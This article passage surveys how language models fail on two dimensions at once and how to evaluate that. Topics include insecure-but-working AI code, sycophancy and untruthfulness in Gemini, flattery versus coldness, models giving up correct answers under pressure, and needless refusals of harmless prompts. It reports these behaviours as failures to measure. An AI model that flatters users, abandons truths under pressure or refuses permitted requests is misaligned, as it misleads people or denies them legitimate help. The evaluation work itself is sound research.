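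Wu and colleagues also repeated the test for four agents with one extra sentence asking for secure code. The share of programs that were both working and secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2% for GPT-5.6-Sol, and by 16 points for Qwen, 17 for GLM and only one for DeepSeek. GPT-5.6-Sol's functional pass rate hardly changed, falling from 89.1% to 87.6%. Calculating the number of co-failures would also require each agent's separate security pass rate. With the extra sentence, 12.4% of GPT-5.6-Sol's programs did not work, and anywhere from none to all of those could have been insecure.

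### Working but insecure code over successive releases

Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, tested whether newer models write safer code. They compared 32 models from seven families over three successive releases. The families were Google's Gemini, OpenAI's GPT and five with downloadable weights. The models were tested on CWEval, a set of 119 short coding tasks in five languages with tests of both function and security. Each model wrote 100 programs per task, for a total of 380,800.

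Their main measure is the *functionality-security gap*, the share of programs that work minus the share that both work and are secure. For a single attempt, this is the share of programs that work but are insecure, which is one cell of the two-by-two table. Joint failure, where a program neither works nor is secure, is another cell, and its rate can differ widely from the gap. The Sonnet 5.5 programs had a gap of 3.5 percentage points and a joint failure rate of 15.3%. In Wu and colleagues' study, Claude Fable 5 had a gap of 66 points and a joint failure rate of 8.7%.

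An earlier study concluded that models were getting "smarter, but not safer", because the gap narrowed for GPT and Claude Sonnet models but not for Llama. Santos de Moura and colleagues found a more favorable trend. In all seven families, the newest release wrote more code that was both working and secure than the oldest did. Every family narrowed the gap significantly on at least one measure, but none closed it. Google's newest large model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did not narrow it significantly when models had one attempt per task.

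Security can improve even when the gap stays constant. Suppose 60% of one model's programs work and 40% both work and are secure, while its successor's figures are 80% and 60%. The gap is 20 points for both models, but the share of working programs that are insecure falls from a third to a quarter. Santos de Moura and colleagues give much the same explanation for Google's result, in which function improved almost as fast as security.

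The gap also means something different when models get several attempts. With 50 attempts per task, a model gets credit for function if at least one program works, and for both function and security if at least one program works and is secure. The gap is the chance that the model produces at least one working program but none that is also secure. This may matter to someone who can test 50 programs for security and pick the best, but it does not describe the program a typical user receives.

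An improving average can hide a weakness that stays the same or gets worse. Most models still wrote programs that let an attacker forge log entries or insert lines into a web response's header. The newest Google and OpenAI models did worse than their predecessors on some errors involving memory and integer arithmetic. Smaller models usually wrote less secure programs than large models in the same family, although the difference shrank over time and Gemini 3.7 Flash was an exception. Santos de Moura and colleagues therefore advise developers to rerun security tests whenever they change models.

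### Flattery and untruthfulness in Gemini

*Sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, often seems to require saying something false. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) examined 8,830 responses from eight versions of Gemini to 350 prompts designed to invite sycophancy. Some were requests for praise, some contained a false premise, and others were requests for approval of something unethical. The models answered each prompt with no special instruction, with a short instruction to challenge false premises, and with a longer one that gave steps for checking the facts.

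Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview graded every response from 1 to 5 for sycophancy, untruthfulness and compliance with the request, where 5 is the worst score. Sycophancy and untruthfulness scores had a rank correlation of 0.40. This is a sample-level correlation, but it pools responses across models, prompt types and instructions, all of which could affect both scores.

Sycophancy differed between these groups. It averaged 2.21 with no instruction, 1.16 with the short instruction and 1.42 with the longer one. Without instructions, it averaged 3.27 for requests for praise and 1.72 for unethical proposals. If untruthfulness varied in the same way, pooling the groups could by itself produce a correlation between the two scores.

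The published averages allow a rough check of how much the instructions could contribute. About 6% of responses received an untruthfulness score above 1. Even if all of these came from models with no instruction, the differences between the three conditions would produce an ordinary correlation of only about 0.16, so the instructions alone are unlikely to explain the result. But the type of prompt and the model could add to the effect. Ruling this out would require correlations within each combination of model, instruction and type of prompt.

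Keough computed the correlation separately for three generations of Gemini and found 0.30 for Gemini 2.0, 0.41 for 2.5 and 0.50 for 3.0, so differences between the generations do not explain the overall correlation. Keough concludes that sycophancy harms accuracy more with each generation. That may be true, but a correlation also depends on how often each failure occurs. Because 94% of all responses had the lowest untruthfulness score, the rank correlation could reach only about 0.45 to 0.5, which makes the observed 0.40 stronger than it looks. For the same reason, if a larger share of Gemini 3.0's responses scored above the minimum, its correlation could be higher even if sycophancy affected accuracy no more than before.

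A more serious problem is that one grader produced both scores in a single pass, without checking facts against a reference, so a halo effect may have inflated the correlation. Keough acknowledges this possibility and describes the result as co-occurrence within one evaluator's judgments. Some responses also have no clear truth value. In one example, a user claimed to have invented a color called "Blellow", and the model called it a breakthrough and the user a visionary. The response is plainly sycophantic, but it is unclear which fact a truthfulness grader should check.

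Human ratings do not resolve the matter. The author and four other people, including three relatives, rated 73 of the responses. Their sycophancy scores had a rank correlation of only 0.23 with the grader's. They also had trouble separating sycophancy from compliance. Their scores for the two correlated at 0.71, compared with 0.07 for the grader on the same responses. The grader's own repeated votes differed on all 73 responses, so agreement might be better on clearer cases.

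The audit's compliance scores show more clearly that one failure can nearly guarantee another without the reverse being true. The grader found that the model had carried out the request in 383 responses, of which 347 (91%) scored at least 3 for sycophancy. Yet 83% of all responses that scored at least 3 had refused or challenged the request. For example, when one user wanted to claim 90% of a house as a home office, Gemini declined but said it could "absolutely validate the spirit" of the user's protest. Phi is about 0.35, close to its maximum of 0.39. A test that checks only whether the model refused would miss most of the sycophantic responses, even though almost every response it flagged would be sycophantic.

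### Flattery and coldness

Models can also fail users in the opposite way, by being correct but cold. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) scored conversations on both dimensions. In each of 500 scenarios, a language model played a user who put pressure on the tested model in a ten-turn conversation, with five turns on each side. In one illustration, a team lead wants help with a complaint that a colleague deliberately missed a deadline. A sycophantic model agrees without evidence, while a cold one correctly says that the evidence is lacking but ignores the user's frustration. The paper calls this coldness a failure of *calibrated validation*, a category that also includes exaggerating what users feel or overriding their decisions.

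They tested eight models with an ordinary system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) and again with one that told the model to put accuracy first. A separate language model graded every conversation on each dimension. The table pools the eight models and compares the observed joint failure rate with two versions of the independence baseline:

| | Ordinary prompt | Accuracy prompt |
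|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy failures | 45.7% | 10.6% |
| Validation failures | 6.3% | 18.4% |
| Both, expected from the pooled rates | 2.9% | 2.0% |
| Both, expected from each model's own rates | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Both, observed | 2.0% | 1.5% |

With the ordinary prompt, both failures occurred in 2.0% of conversations, compared with the 2.9% expected from the pooled rates. The failures might exclude each other because a model that flatters the user or takes their side is unlikely to ignore their feelings.

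But more than half of the shortfall comes from differences between the models. Grok 4.6 had one of the lowest sycophancy rates and by far the highest rate of validation failures, at 26.4%, while no other model exceeded 5.2%. Multiplying each model's two failure rates and averaging the products gives an expected joint rate of only 2.3%, or about 93 joint failures in about 4,000 conversations, compared with 80 observed. The difference is roughly twice what chance alone typically produces, and rounding in the published percentages makes it even less certain.

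With the accuracy prompt, joint failures are no longer rarer than expected within models. Both failures occurred in 1.5% of outputs. If they were independent, the expected share would be 2.0% based on the pooled failure rates and 1.4% based on each model's own rates. So models that failed more often on one dimension tended to fail less often on the other, but within a model the two failures were close to independent.

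The accuracy prompt had strong, opposite effects on the two dimensions. In the scenarios designed to test each one, it reduced Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy rate from 64.4% to 7.4% and raised its rate of validation failures from 5.5% to 41.8%. All eight models became less sycophantic, and validation failures increased for all of them, although for three the increase could be due to chance. This comparison of the same models and scenarios under two sets of instructions is the relevant one for a developer who wants to know whether reducing sycophancy makes a model colder. These changes could occur even if phi were exactly zero within each condition.

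The trade-off is also avoidable. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote a third prompt that asked for both accuracy and warmth and tested it on four of the models. Sycophancy fell by roughly half or more, and validation failures were no more common than with the ordinary prompt. They tuned this prompt to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

The two failures do not exclude each other more strongly within a model partly because each score covers a whole conversation and reflects its worst turn. A model can ignore the user's distress in one reply and give in to pressure two replies later, so the conversation fails on both dimensions even though no single reply does. A single reply can also fail on both. For example, a reply that calls the frustrated team lead "traumatized" by a malicious colleague is sycophantic and misrepresents what the user said.

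The correlation across models is as unstable here as it was for the coding agents. With the ordinary prompt, the two failure rates correlate at −0.48 across all eight models but at +0.46 when Grok is excluded.

### Right and wrong answers under pressure

Another way to study sycophancy is to challenge a model's answer and see whether it changes. Pokharel and Agrawal (2026), in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, point out that a model that abandons a right answer has a different problem from one that did not know the answer. They asked three models multiple-choice questions in six languages, drawn from TruthfulQA and a multilingual version of MMLU. They recorded whether the first answer was right, then objected in one of four ways, such as claiming that most people disagreed.

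Each trial has two yes-or-no outcomes. They describe two successive answers instead of one, but the table works in the same way. The last column is the phi coefficient between giving a wrong first answer and changing it:

| Model and benchmark | Changed a right answer | Changed a wrong answer | All changes | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 23.4% | 41.2% | 64.6% | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 32.1% | 42.3% | 74.4% | 0.24 |
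| Qwen 2.5 7B, TruthfulQA | 22.9% | 26.9% | 49.8% | 0.37 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 28.2% | 23.9% | 52.1% | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, TruthfulQA | 16.5% | 14.7% | 31.2% | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, MMLU | 18.6% | 14.1% | 32.7% | 0.39 |

Pokharel and Agrawal argue that similar overall rates of changed answers can hide different failures. They compare Llama on TruthfulQA with Qwen on MMLU, but those rates are 64.6% and 52.1%, which are not very similar. Qwen's results on the two benchmarks are a better comparison, because it changed its answer about half the time on both. Of those changes, 46% on TruthfulQA and 54% on MMLU were away from a right answer. The argument is correct in principle, since the same total can have different parts, but the difference here is modest.

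In all six rows, models were more likely to change wrong answers than right ones. GPT-5.4 mini changed 64% of its wrong answers on TruthfulQA and 21% of its right ones. The model may have been less sure of its wrong answers, in which case changing them would often be sensible. Of the changes from a wrong answer, 40 to 45% led to the right one. On a question with four options, switching at random from a wrong answer would give the right one a third of the time. A high rate of changed answers therefore partly reflects corrected mistakes, and counting every change as sycophancy overstates the harm.

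Across languages, however, Pokharel and Agrawal report that accuracy correlated positively with the share of right answers abandoned, for all three models on both benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, for example, Qwen answered 70% of questions correctly in English and 60% in Japanese, but it abandoned 64% of its right answers in English and only 10% in Japanese. Correlations recomputed from their published rates are positive in five of the six cases, from 0.44 to 0.81, but the correlation for GPT-5.4 mini on MMLU is −0.15. Each correlation covers only six languages, so it is weak evidence by itself.

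In the individual trials, the models gave up right answers less readily than wrong ones. Someone who saw only the language averages might conclude the opposite, that knowing an answer makes a model more willing to give it up. The two findings are compatible because the comparison between languages measures only how often the model abandoned right answers in each language. Qwen may be more responsive to objections in English, whether or not its first answer was right.

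Pokharel and Agrawal tried four additional instructions, expecting the two kinds of change to need different remedies. The instructions that worked best, for both right and wrong first answers, told the model to reason briefly before answering, either in the language of the question or in English. Choosing the best instruction for each of the four combinations of outcomes, rather than using the best single instruction throughout, reduced the rate at which models abandoned right answers by at most another 0.39 percentage points.

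## Designing evaluations for the question being asked

Before choosing prompts or graders, testers should decide what they will do with the results, because that determines whether average scores are enough.

### Matching the analysis to the decision

| Decision | Result needed |
|---|---|
| Whether to drop one of two similar benchmarks | Correlation of average scores across models |
| Which model to use when one property matters | Each model's average score on that property |
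| Which model to use when answers must be both safe and true | Each model's share of answers that are both |
| Whether a filter for unsafe answers will also remove false ones | Share of the chosen model's false answers that are unsafe |
| Whether one repair will fix two failures | Both grades for the same output, before and after the repair |
| How much harm comes from failures that compound | Joint failure rate |

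Average scores can lead someone to choose the wrong model if they need answers that are both safe and true. Suppose one model fails on both safety and truthfulness for the same 20% of prompts, so 80% of its answers are both safe and true. A second model has better averages, failing on only 15% of prompts on each dimension. But its safety and truthfulness failures never occur on the same prompt, so only 70% of its answers are both safe and true.

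Harm depends on co-failure only if the two failures make each other worse. Let $h_1$ be the harm from an unsafe answer, $h_2$ the harm from a false one, and $h_{12}$ the extra harm when one answer is both. The expected harm per answer is

$$H = h_1 a + h_2 b + h_{12}\, j$$

If the combination causes no extra harm, the last term disappears and the two failure rates are enough to calculate the expected harm. But if both rates are 20%, each failure causes 1 unit of harm and the combination adds 3 more, the expected harm could be from 0.4 to 1.0 units, depending on the joint failure rate $j$.

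Failures that occur together may have separate causes, so a high joint failure rate does not show that one repair will fix both. Repairing an output and grading it again tests this directly. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* describes an experiment that did this with 465 programs. Models could revise a program up to twice after seeing which visible tests it had failed, and hidden tests graded the first and last versions. One program that had failed on both function and security passed both after a single revision. Another ended up secure but failed a test of deleting nested files.

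With one form of feedback, 80 of the 465 programs went from failing the hidden functional tests, security tests or both to passing both. Forty of these already worked and needed only a security fix. The other 40 had failed the functional tests, but the published totals do not show how many of them had also failed the security tests. To show how often a revision fixed both failures, the researchers would need to publish how many programs moved between each of the four combinations of passing and failing the two kinds of test. Even those counts would not show whether the same edit fixed both failures, because a single revision can contain two unrelated edits.

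### Collecting two grades for every response

When the decision depends on co-failure, the evaluation needs the following steps:

1. Define failure on each dimension, and state whether one failure automatically counts as the other.
2. Choose prompts that can produce both failures. Trivia questions rarely draw unsafe answers, so they reveal little about co-failure with safety.
3. Collect several responses to each prompt, and grade every response on both dimensions.
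4. Use a separate grader for each dimension, without showing either one the other's verdict. Check both against human labels for every model.
5. Record empty, blocked and ungradable responses separately from passes and failures.
6. Publish the counts of all four outcomes, plus the missing responses, for each model and each category of prompt.

Graders need checking even when they are ordinary software. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite a study of code written by GitHub Copilot. The scanning program CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18% of samples, while people who inspected the code found it in 74%. A co-failure rate based on the scanner alone would have left out most of the insecure programs.

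Recording missing responses separately lets readers choose whether to count them. Suppose a filter blocks 10 of a model's 100 responses, and 5 of the remaining 90 are both unsafe and false. Someone studying the whole service would report a joint failure rate of 5%, while someone studying only the text that reached users would report 5 out of 90, or 5.6%. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) logs blocks from a provider's filter separately from the model's own refusals.

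Evaluations also need to publish counts for all four outcomes. SeCodePLT, another benchmark that Santos de Moura and colleagues describe, sorts programs into three classes: failing, working but insecure, and working and secure. These classes are enough to calculate the share of programs that are both working and secure, but not the rate of co-failure, because the failing class combines secure and insecure programs.

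If there are several responses per prompt, the four totals do not show whether co-failures come from a few difficult prompts or many. Testers can solve this by publishing the four counts for every prompt, identifying each prompt by a code number instead of its text.

### Joint and conditional success

Researchers who study secure code usually count successes instead of failures. *Joint success* is the share of programs that both work and are secure. *Conditional success* is the share of working programs that are secure. If $a$ is the failure rate on function, $b$ the failure rate on security and $j$ the joint failure rate, then

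$$\text{joint success} = 1 - a - b + j, \qquad \text{conditional success} = \frac{1 - a - b + j}{1 - a}$$

For the Claude Sonnet 5.5 programs in the first section, joint success was 81.2% and conditional success was 483 out of 504, or 95.8%.

The measures of Fu and colleagues, which *SEEK* (2026) still treats as standard, also cover models that write several programs per task. Suppose a model writes $n$ programs for a task and $s$ of them pass both kinds of test. If we draw $k$ of the programs at random, the chance that at least one passes both is

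$$1 - \binom{n-s}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The published score averages this chance over all tasks. If 20 of 100 programs pass both, the chance of drawing at least one that does is 20% with one draw and 68% with five. As with the functionality-security gap, only the score for one draw describes what a typical user receives.

Security scores that don't account for whether the code works can be even more misleading than Fu and colleagues found. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026) reports that CodeQL rated 98.5% of the code from a method called PromSec as secure, but only 15.5% was both secure and working under a stricter evaluation. Non-working code made up 37 to 60% of the outputs in the study, and scanners were especially likely to rate it as secure.

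Users often want to know how far to trust a program that seems to work, and conditional success helps answer this. Ren (2026), in *False Security Confidence in Benign LLM Code Generation*, proposes reporting its complement, the share of working programs that are insecure. Ren argues that dividing by all programs would mix up security with general coding ability, since a model whose code rarely works can't produce many programs that work but are insecure. Ren also advises never reporting the conditional rate alone.

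*Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors*, which compares ways of making open coding models write safer code, shows why that advice is sound. The table below covers two methods applied to StarCoder2-3B. Its last two rows are derived from the published rates.

| | DeepGuard | SecVecCoder |
|---|---|---|
| Working programs | 60.0% | 89.2% |
| Conditional success | 99.2% | 83.9% |
| Joint success | 59.5% | 74.8% |
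| Working but insecure | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Not working | 40.0% | 10.8% |

DeepGuard scores higher on conditional success, and SecVecCoder scores higher on joint success. A developer who will notice broken code but not a security flaw may well prefer DeepGuard, while one who has every program checked for security would get more usable code from SecVecCoder.

Conditional rates are also hard to compare because each model's rate covers only the tasks on which its own code worked. Suppose a benchmark has 50 tasks that are easy to make secure and 50 that are hard:

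| | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks: secure programs out of working ones | 45 of 50 (90%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| Hard tasks: secure programs out of working ones | 10 of 50 (20%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| All tasks: secure programs out of working ones | 55 of 100 (55%) | 41 of 60 (68%) |

The strong model's working code is more often secure on both kinds of task, yet the weak model's working code is more often secure overall. The weak model rarely produces working code on the hard tasks, so those tasks barely lower its overall rate. Conditioning on working code therefore does not fully separate security from coding ability.

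One remedy is to calculate the rate within each kind of task, then average those rates using the same weights for every model. With equal weights, the rates are 55% for the strong model and 45% for the weak one. Another is to compare the models only on tasks where all of them produced working code. When Wu and colleagues did this for their six coding agents, 271 of the 450 tasks remained and every agent's rate changed by less than one percentage point. That is reassuring for their study, but the tasks that remain may be unusually easy, and adding one weak model to the comparison can remove many of them.

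Testers should also report how they combined results across tasks. Suppose a model writes ten programs for each of two tasks. On the first task, all ten work and nine are secure. On the second, only one works, and it is insecure. Pooling the programs gives a conditional success rate of 9 out of 11, or 82%, but averaging the two tasks' rates gives 45%. If no program works on the second task, its rate is undefined. Ren would exclude such a task, while *Task Vectors* sets its rate to zero, which penalizes the model a second time for lacking coding ability. The formula in *Task Vectors* averages over tasks, but the published rates match the pooled calculation to within rounding.

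### What a joint score hides

A common objection to joint success rates is that they do not show which dimension failed. A rate of 60% could come from a model whose code always works but is secure 60% of the time, or from one whose code is always secure but works 60% of the time, and the two models need different improvements.

The objection is right about a joint score published alone. In their survey *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recommend joint success as the main measure but say that testers must also report the two dimensions separately. They warn against averaging the dimensions, which can hide a catastrophic failure on one of them. A model with 99% working code and 1% secure code has the same average as a model with 50% on each, but at most 1% of the first model's programs can be both working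 and secure. Reporting the four counts avoids both problems, because readers can calculate all of these rates from them.

Even the four counts do not show why an output failed. In one run described in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026), a model given a set of security requirements failed six tasks that it had passed without them. In four of the six, the code was stricter than the tests allowed. One program would not start with the 11-character secret that the benchmark supplied. Another required passwords of at least eight characters, while the test used "pass1".

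A developer might well want both programs, but they fail functional tests. Tests like these make security and function seem to conflict more than they do. The experiment had only about a 14% chance of detecting a 12.5-point change in joint success, so reading the failed programs was more informative than comparing the scores.

A strict joint score also treats a program that fails one functional test the same as one that fails them all. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications* therefore reports a second measure that gives secure programs partial credit for the functional tests they pass. The second measure is useful for tracking progress, but the strict score better indicates whether a program is ready to use.

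### Failures that need different prompts

Some pairs of failures can't occur on the same prompt. For example, a model can fail by answering a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one that looks harmful. If every request is either harmful or harmless, testers can see only one of these mistakes on any given prompt, however many responses they collect.

Matched pairs are the closest substitute. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that use alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). It also contains 200 clearly unsafe questions made by slightly editing the safe ones, such as how to kill a person. Of the safe questions, 150 have their own unsafe counterpart. The other 100, which concern discrimination or privacy, share 50 unsafe counterparts, each matched to two safe questions.

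In tests with safe and unsafe questions, Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 22%. GPT-4 answered nearly all the safe questions and refused all but one of the unsafe ones. A version of Mistral without safety instructions refused almost none of the safe questions, but it complied with even the most unsafe ones.

With pairs, testers can count how often a model handles both questions correctly. A model that refuses everything, answers everything, or reacts only to the word "kill" scores zero, because it either refuses both questions in a pair or answers both, and so makes exactly one mistake on every pair. If it refuses both questions in some pairs and answers both in others, phi between the two kinds of mistake is −1.

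A strongly negative phi across pairs would therefore support Röttger and colleagues' explanation that models refuse needlessly because they are too sensitive to certain words. Testers should describe it as a result about pairs, not as a measurement of co-failure on one prompt, and should keep the groups of three together when they calculate its uncertainty.

XSTest is now too easy for many models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests*, which tested six models, reports that the classic benchmarks of needless refusal are close to saturated, with almost every model doing well on them. Newer studies use harder pairs. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), some pairs name the same event or institution in both prompts, but one prompt asks for an explanation and the other asks the model to advocate or persuade.

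*The Safety Operator* (2026) adds 200 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, written by Claude Opus 4.6, to an existing set of 100. The new harmless prompts share sensitive keywords with the harmful ones and leave out obvious reassurances, such as the word "prevent" in a question about how to prevent a crime. Models almost never refuse prompts with such reassurances, so pairs that include them provide little information. They refuse about 18 to 20% of the new harmless prompts.

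If pairs are not available, testers can at least cover the same topics with both kinds of prompt. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, had a language model write harmful requests in ten categories, such as violence and privacy, and rewrite each as five requests meant to look harmful but be safe. Three other models then voted on whether each rewrite was safe. This produced 80,000 safe prompts, including about 1,000 hard ones, and a separate set of 600 toxic prompts.

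Across 32 models, refusal rates on the toxic prompts and on the hard safe prompts had a rank correlation of 0.89, the same trade-off that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found. This correlation is useful when choosing a model, but it can't show whether a model both answers toxic prompts and refuses safe ones on the same subject.

The size of the correlation should also be interpreted with some caution. Cui and colleagues chose hard prompts that several leading models had refused, so the selection raised those models' refusal rates. They estimated that about 1.8% of the prompts that passed the vote could still be toxic. The share is probably higher among the hard prompts, since models are more likely to refuse toxic prompts.

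Comparing a model's two failure rates across the ten categories would show whether it refuses too often on the same topics where it complies too often. This compares topic averages, so it has the usual limits of averages. If every prompt had an ID for the harmful request it came from, readers could make a finer comparison by matching safe and toxic rewrites of the same request.

In other cases, testers should say that they tested the two failures on different prompts and did not measure co-failure. They can still report both failure rates and the correlation between them across models.

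### Releasing results for every prompt

Most of the calculations in the earlier sections would be unnecessary if testers published what each model did on each prompt. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that they should do so by default, whenever law and ethics permit. The releases it proposes would include the prompts, test conditions, model responses and individual scores in a standard format.

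The main argument is that average scores hide faults in benchmarks. One example is a test of simple deduction. A typical question says that Emily is a wolf and wolves are afraid of mice, then asks what Emily is afraid of. The researchers grouped the questions by which models got them right. The groups almost perfectly matched the answers. One contained all 240 questions whose answer was "sheep", and another contained 326 of the 332 whose answer was "wolf". Success therefore depended partly on a model's tendency to name a particular animal, which no average score could have revealed.

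To show that such releases are practical, the researchers built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to more than 160,000 prompts. Studying co-failure requires several scores for each response, and OpenEval's format allows them. But archiving a safety benchmark and a truthfulness benchmark together does not help if they share no prompts and each response has only one kind of score. The greater benefit is that the responses remain available, so someone can grade old safety responses for truthfulness years later, even if the developer has withdrawn the model.

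AIMS, a Stanford collection, also publishes item-level results, including for safety tests. Its data for *SimpleSafetyTests* cover 81 models and 100 blunt requests about severe harms such as self-harm and violence. AIMS marks both this test and SORRY-Bench as saturated, which makes them less useful here. On SORRY-Bench, eight of the 31 models had the same outcome on every prompt tested, so phi between safety and anything else is undefined for them. Item-level data from harder tests would be more useful.

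Some projects have good reasons to use averages. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index of capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains the method, which uses the same kind of curve as item response theory but treats each whole benchmark as a single question. It estimates a capability for each model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark. The researchers fitted the curves to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

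Leaving out the benchmarks without item-level data would have narrowed the range of tasks and difficulties. But using averages makes the result depend on arbitrary choices about what counts as a benchmark. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions and answers were the same. This drawback is acceptable for comparing models over time.

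### Contamination, hazardous content and cost

The most common objection to releasing item-level data is that it may lead to *contamination*, where developers train models on the published prompts, deliberately or by accident, and so inflate later scores. According to the item-level proposal, secrecy causes problems too, because developers can filter benchmark questions out of their training data only if they know the questions, and outsiders need item-level results to investigate suspected cheating.

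The proposal also suggests holding some prompts back, limiting access to registered researchers who accept terms of use, or delaying release until an evaluation cycle ends. It acknowledges that nobody has yet shown how well these safeguards work in practice. But the concern about contamination applies to publishing the prompts and reference answers. Releasing only pass/fail results, with prompts identified by code numbers, gives a developer almost nothing to train on.

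Hazardous content is a stronger reason for restriction. A response that fails a test about weapons may contain usable instructions, and a prompt that defeats one model's safeguards may work on other models. The responses that reveal the most about safety failures can therefore be the most dangerous to publish. Testers can handle this well by publishing the outcomes under code numbers and letting only approved researchers read the text. Other readers can then study co-failure, although they have to trust the graders' verdicts.

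Testers who can't release even that much can publish joint counts. An evaluation of 12 models in ten categories needs only 120 two-by-two tables, none of which reveals a prompt or a response. The tables show how often the graders recorded both failures, which usually can't be determined from average scores. Readers can use these counts to calculate every joint and conditional rate and compare it with the independence baseline. They can't regrade responses or identify the prompts that led to failures, and they can't calculate reliable confidence intervals if there are several responses per prompt.

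According to the proposal, testers have already paid to generate the responses. The remaining work is to convert, check and upload them, and shared software can do part of it. By the proposal's own account, maintaining a common archive needs steady funding.

Grading responses on a second dimension can be expensive. If 12 models each give five responses to 1,000 prompts, it takes 60,000 more verdicts, and experts may have to check facts for each one. Sampling reduces that number. Suppose an inexpensive grader has found 3,000 of the 60,000 responses unsafe. Experts could check the truthfulness of all 3,000 and of 3,000 randomly chosen safe responses. If 40% of the unsafe responses and 10% of the sampled safe ones are false, there are 1,200 co-failures (responses that are both unsafe and false) and about 5,700 responses that are false but safe. This is enough to fill in the two-by-two table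 of safety and truthfulness with a tenth of the expert verdicts. To report each model separately, testers would sample safe responses from every model and weight each model's sample by its number of safe responses.
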